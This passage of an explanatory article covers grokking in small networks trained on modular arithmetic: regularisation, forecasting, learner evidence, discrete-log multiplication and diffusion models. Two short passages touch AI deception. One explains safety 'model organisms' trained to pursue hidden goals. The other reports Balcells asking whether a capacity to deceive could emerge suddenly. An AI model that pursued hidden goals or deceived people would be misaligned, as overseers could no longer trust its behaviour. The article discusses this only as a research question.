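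Other forms of regularisation can replace weight decay if they favour the general method. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, led to grokking in all three runs at each of two settings. An ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes many weights to zero, never did. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the ℓ1 penalty concentrates the computation in few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm needs many neurons and few frequencies.

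*Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, by Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, applies an ℓ1 penalty to the frequencies in the embedding and unembedding. The resulting models showed no grokking delay and trained up to three times faster. This supports the view that grokking is delayed because finding a few clean frequencies takes so long, although designing the penalty requires knowing the form of the solution in advance.

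An explicit penalty is not always necessary. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained two-layer networks without attention, using plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss, and they grokked without regularization. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) likewise finds that deep networks made only of linear layers can generalise on suitably structured data without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent itself favours some solutions.

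He and colleagues describe how weight decay affects individual neurons in a two-layer network trained on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. During memorization, all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different speeds, producing a rough set of waves. At this stage the network correctly answers the training sums and their mirror images (b + a for a + b) but no others. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply. The weights as a whole are still growing at this point and start to shrink only around step 10,000. In the ARENA network, the total squared weight falls throughout circuit formation and cleanup. The drop in test loss therefore doesn't require the total weight to shrink, but both networks do lose frequencies that the algorithm doesn't need.

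*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that showing how Fourier waves solve the task does not explain why the model learns them during training. Its proposed explanation is the training data, which determine the leading terms of the gradients and therefore which waves grow.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared architectures and decay settings on addition modulo 97. For networks without attention, the useful range was narrow:

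- At a decay of 10⁻⁵, they memorised but did not grok within 400,000 steps.
- At 10⁻³, they grokked about 25,000 steps after memorising.
- At 2 × 10⁻³, they could not even memorise.

One-layer transformers, trained with a different optimiser, failed to grok at a weight decay of 0.01 but succeeded at every setting from 0.1 to 5. Manir and Rupa conclude that transformers take 1.9 times as long to grok as the simpler networks when each uses its best setting. They chose 5 as the best setting for transformers based on three runs, but over five runs the average delay at 5 was 50,800 steps, the same as at 1. The activation function also interacted with weight decay. Networks using GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, grokked 4.3 times sooner than ReLU networks in one configuration, but did not grok at all when the network was narrower and the decay stronger.

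### Forecasting the jump

Restricted and excluded loss explain the jump only in hindsight. A learner knows to watch frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 only because the network at epoch 40,000 relies on them. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest, and they report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. This still requires knowing in advance that the network will use waves, and the curves don't predict when it will grok. Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no general way to predict the timing. All five of their runs finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but they grokked at different times.

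575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* shows how uncertain a forecast would be. In this separate run modulo 113, one frequency formed a clean circle in the embedding by epoch 4,100. The other three followed at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300, and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. Frequency 6 also grew until about epoch 9,000, then almost vanished. In an earlier run with the same settings, random seed and training pairs, frequency 6 survived, and the network ended with five frequencies instead of four. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding differences on the GPU.

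A measure that does not assume waves would be easier to transfer to other tasks. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measures loops in the point cloud of a transformer's embeddings, along with restricted and excluded accuracy, as the model learns to add modulo 197. But the loop appears at the same time as grokking, so it gives little warning.

The size of the weights may be more useful. Among Manir and Rupa's five configurations of equal width, the delay ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps, but the typical weight at grokking was always between 0.016 and 0.025. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a similar regularity on sparse parity, the task of deciding whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones. Varying the learning rate over a fourfold range changed the time to grok about fourfold, but the overall size of the weights at grokking by only about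 3%. Someone who had measured this threshold in one run could try to estimate when a similar run would reach it. The method would fail for a network like He and colleagues', in which the test loss drops while the weights are still growing.

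## Evidence from learners and other models: what the case teaches

The ARENA network can only add modulo 113, a task that doesn't require a neural network. What learners gain from reverse-engineering it depends on whether the same methods work on other networks.

### A model organism for delayed generalization

Biologists study fruit flies because they breed quickly, are easy to control, and can reveal things that apply to other species. The ARENA network plays a similar role in the study of delayed generalization. Learners can run every input and read every weight, and they know the correct answer to every sum. Training another network is also quick. 575-lab reports that a run of 40,000 epochs takes about 21 minutes on an L4, a data-centre GPU, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor, so learners can test in an afternoon whether a result holds for other random seeds.

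In AI safety, "model organism" often has the narrower meaning of a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, for example by pursuing a hidden goal, so that they can test ways of detecting the misbehavior. The ARENA network is not one in this sense. It has no goals and no one to deceive, and it cannot behave differently when tested because its input doesn't distinguish a test from any other sum.

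Balcells connects grokking to safety by asking whether self-perception or the ability to deceive might also emerge suddenly in training. The network shows that a test score can stay flat while the computation behind it changes a great deal, but because it only adds numbers, it can't show whether deception would develop in the same way. The delay in generalising also depends on thousands of passes through a training set small enough to memorise, whereas language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times.

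### What learners report

Balcells gives the most detailed evidence about this exercise set, naming several obstacles besides its general difficulty. One was how the exercises plot the embedding matrix. He expected to look at the 128 values that represent a single number. Instead, the plots follow one of those values across all 113 numbers, which is the only way to see the waves.

He also says that he understood part of Nanda's explanation of grokking only superficially. Nanda argues that the gradients for memorising different examples point in arbitrary directions and cancel out if the network lacks the capacity to memorise everything, while the gradients for the general method reinforce each other. He had already taken the argument about ReLU and multiplication partly on trust. Both arguments explain why something happens, and neither is easy to check with a few lines of code.

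His notebook shows that correct results can come with incorrect explanations. In the ablation that lowers the loss about 190-fold, the text describes projecting the neurons' activations onto the trig terms, but the code projects the logits. His cosine formula also has a sign error, which doesn't affect the results because the code uses the correct signs. Testing the code would catch neither mistake, because both are in the written explanation.

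ARENA's surveys cover more people but are less specific. In the seventh run, in January and February 2026, ARENA asked 29 participants to rate their skills at the start and end of the programme. Their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10. Among the 26 participants in the eighth run, in May and June, it rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Confidence in mechanistic interpretability as a whole rose less, from 3.7 to 7.0 in the seventh run and from 3.7 to 6.4 in the eighth.

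These figures are almost no evidence about the grokking exercises. Neither report lists grokking among the topics of interpretability week, and neither survey had a control group. The participants were also unusual, since ARENA had selected them from about 370 applicants for the seventh run and 571 for the eighth. ARENA acknowledges that self-assessment is imperfect and asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right, while in the eighth most thought their ratings had been broadly accurate. But this check relies on the same people's judgement as the original ratings.

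A better test would give learners an unfamiliar network and ask them what algorithm it runs. Each of Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which were inspired by ARENA's monthly challenges, comes with a small trained network that would suit this test. One network counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list.

Finished exercises also don't show how the researchers decided what to try next. In the three-part video *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, Nanda and his co-author Jess Smith code a replication of the paper and discuss each step.

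### Choosing a basis

The exercises teach learners to look for a basis in which a confusing pattern becomes simple. Modular multiplication shows how much that simplicity depends on the choice of basis. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) extended the Fourier analysis to modular operations other than addition. They found that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies rather than a small set of key ones, so multiplication seemed to require a different and messier algorithm.

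In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network with the same design and settings as the ARENA network to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. It grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, much like the addition network. In the usual Fourier basis, its embedding looked as dense as the earlier work had reported. None of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its Fourier energy at a single frequency.

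Nguyen then reordered the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. For example, 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 40 and 3⁸ leaves 7, so the logarithms of 40 and 7 are 7 and 8. Multiplying two numbers modulo 113 adds their logarithms modulo 112. Here the logarithms add to 15, and both 40 × 7 and 3¹⁵ leave a remainder of 54.

In this order, 17, 51, 40 and 7 are neighbours because their logarithms are 5, 6, 7 and 8. A smooth wave along the new order therefore looks like noise in the old one. The usual spectrum is so flat because a wave in the logarithm has equal strength at every nonzero frequency of the ordinary Fourier transform modulo a prime, which is a classical result on Gauss sums.

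After the reordering, the embedding had just four key frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, and 496 of the 512 neurons passed the 85% threshold. The proposed algorithm is the same as for addition, with logarithms in place of the numbers:

logit for c ≈ Σ_k A_k cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/112)

Here A_k is the strength of frequency k. Nguyen found similarly sparse patterns for ten primes between 59 and 113. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, but for 113 it appeared in about 80% of the random seeds, and the rest are unexplained.

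### Predicting before ablating

Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in weights and activations, without ablations, so it doesn't yet establish that the network relies on these four frequencies. However, the formula makes a prediction that a learner could test.

Unlike 113, which is prime, 112 shares factors with the frequencies 2, 8 and 56. Waves at these three frequencies all repeat after 56 steps, so they give equal scores to any two answers whose logarithms differ by 56. Such answers always add up to 113, and only frequency 47 distinguishes them. Without that frequency in the logits, the network should be unable to separate 54 from 59 as the answer to 40 × 7, and its overall accuracy should fall to about half unless some weaker signal breaks the ties. Removing any one of the other three should leave the correct answer ahead, because frequency 47 gives its maximum score to that answer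 alone.

The addition network has no such weak point because 113 is prime, so every frequency gives its maximum score only to the correct answer. This fits Balcells's finding that the network stayed accurate when any one of its five groups of neurons was removed. If a learner writes down these predictions before running the ablations, the results can prove the proposed algorithm wrong, whereas an explanation made up afterwards could fit almost any result.

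As a further control, the study guide by arena-in-12-weeks recommends keeping a random set of frequencies of the same size as the key set and comparing the accuracy. It also recommends reporting how much of the original activity remains, since an ablation that keeps nearly everything tests very little. But the guide wrongly describes the paper's progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, as amounts of weight devoted to the key frequencies and to memorisation. These losses measure performance after an ablation, which shows whether the network uses a wave.

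The guide advises taking the key frequencies from the final network and tracking them across the training checkpoints. Choosing the strongest frequencies anew at each checkpoint could hide whether the final circuit already existed. But a fixed set misses frequencies that disappear before the end of training, such as frequency 6 in 575-lab's run. Plotting all 56 frequencies alongside the key ones would show both the final circuit forming and any frequencies that disappear.

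The original research also began with the final network and then turned to its history during training. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda said he worked hard to understand the trained network and that what happened during training then "just fell out".

### Adding with pictures

The method has also worked on a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion model to add modulo 23, using handwritten letters from A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. Given images of U (20) and F (5), the model has to generate an image of C (2), because 25 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. A separate image classifier identifies the letter in the generated image.

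When each letter always had the same image, the model grokked. Its attention layer contained waves of a and b at four main frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. Products of these waves dominated the input to the next layer, before that layer's non-linear function. Attention therefore multiplied the waves, whereas the ARENA network uses the same trigonometric identities but relies largely on the ReLU for the multiplication.

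Kim and colleagues then checked whether the products encoded the sum. Nanda and colleagues had read the relevant directions from the output weights and compared them with the activations. An image-generating model has no row of weights for each answer, so Kim and colleagues put the correct image in the place of the result and estimated the directions from the activations it produced. Along these directions, the products had the signs and pairings that the identities require. This check is somewhat weaker than the original because both sides of the comparison come from activations.

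With 256 different images per letter, the model generated images in two phases, first working out the answer and then refining the drawing. Kim and colleagues tested this by taking an image of a wrong answer, adding noise corresponding to different stages of generation, and checking whether the model could still correct it. They also measured how widely the model's activity was spread over the frequencies. The point at which this spread grew most sharply predicted when correction would fail, with an R² of 0.84.

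This is good evidence that the analysis can carry over to another kind of model. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, since Kim and colleagues chose modular addition because its solution was already known, and leave open whether the mechanisms extend beyond it.

### Larger models and Nanda's assessment

Nguyen used number theory to decide how to reorder the numbers, but researchers have no comparable theory for choosing a basis when a language model summarises a news story. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, which is an obstacle to repeating it on larger models.

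Some findings from small models also hold in larger ones. On AXRP, Nanda's main example was induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. He and his colleagues found them in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. But induction heads are useful for almost any text, because text often repeats, so their presence in larger models doesn't imply that circuits for narrower tasks will appear there too. Nanda said he was unsure how far such findings scale and that there was little data.

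In a talk titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda uses the modular addition paper to argue that mechanistic understanding is "at least possible". He thinks the paper's main achievements were showing this and drawing people to the field, and he says it is his only paper to have led to fan art and T-shirts. He thinks the Fourier algorithm and the explanation of grokking attract too much interest, and he acknowledges that the small model and clean task made the analysis unusually easy.

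By September 2025 he no longer recommended research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and he listed his own grokking work among the field's past fads. He argued that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and that the models are too artificial for more specific insights to generalise. The multiplication and diffusion studies have since produced new findings, but both are limited to modular arithmetic, so they don't contradict his argument.

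Nanda's view of reverse-engineering in general has also changed. *Neel Nanda*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team moved to work it can test on present-day models, using measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems. He believes large models combine some understandable structure with a long tail of minor rules of thumb. Deleting everything outside a few clean components lowers the ARENA network's loss, but if he is right, doing the same to a large model would remove things it uses.

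The case is still used for teaching. Peale and Casacuberta (2026) presented the paper to a reading group in February. Nanda still recommends ARENA to newcomers, but he prioritizes the exercises on the basics of interpretability, then those on activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes), over the grokking set. But he tells newcomers not to worry about novelty or fads in short practice projects, so his objection to toy models applies more to choosing a research topic than to learning the methods.
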